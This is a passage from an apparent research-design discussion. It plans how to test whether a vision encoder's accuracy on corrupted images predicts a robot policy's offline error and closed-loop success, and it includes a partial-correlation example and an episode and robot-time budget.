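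The corruptions have to match as well. The effect of a blur depends on image size, so the researchers should resize photographs and camera images to the encoder's input size and then corrupt them with the same code. They should also check that each severity level changes both kinds of image by a similar amount.

Each encoder would then have three results for every corruption: its accuracy as a classifier, its policy's error on corrupted recordings, and its policy's success rate in closed loop. If classification accuracy didn't predict even the error on recordings, that would probably be because naming objects and choosing actions require different information. If it predicted the error on recordings but not the success rate, the more likely reason would be feedback.

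The analysis should also ask what the corruption score adds to a clean test. Let $x$ be accuracy on corrupted images, $y$ success under corruption and $z$ success with clean images. The partial correlation between $x$ and $y$, with $z$ held fixed, is

$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose an offline corruption score has a correlation of 0.7 with closed-loop success under corruption. If clean success has a correlation of 0.75 with the score and 0.8 with success under corruption, the partial correlation controlling for clean success is only 0.25. Most of what the corruption score predicts could then be learned from a few clean trials.

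With 30 encoders, 15 corruptions at three severity levels, a clean condition and 200 episodes per setting, the experiment would require 276,000 simulated episodes. Running that many two-minute trials on one physical robot would take more than a year without a break. A smaller physical check could use six encoders whose rankings by mCE and clean accuracy differ, and test each with clean images, digital blur, digital noise and oil on the lens. With 90 trials per combination, enough to distinguish success rates of 50% and 70%, this check would take 72 hours of robot time.
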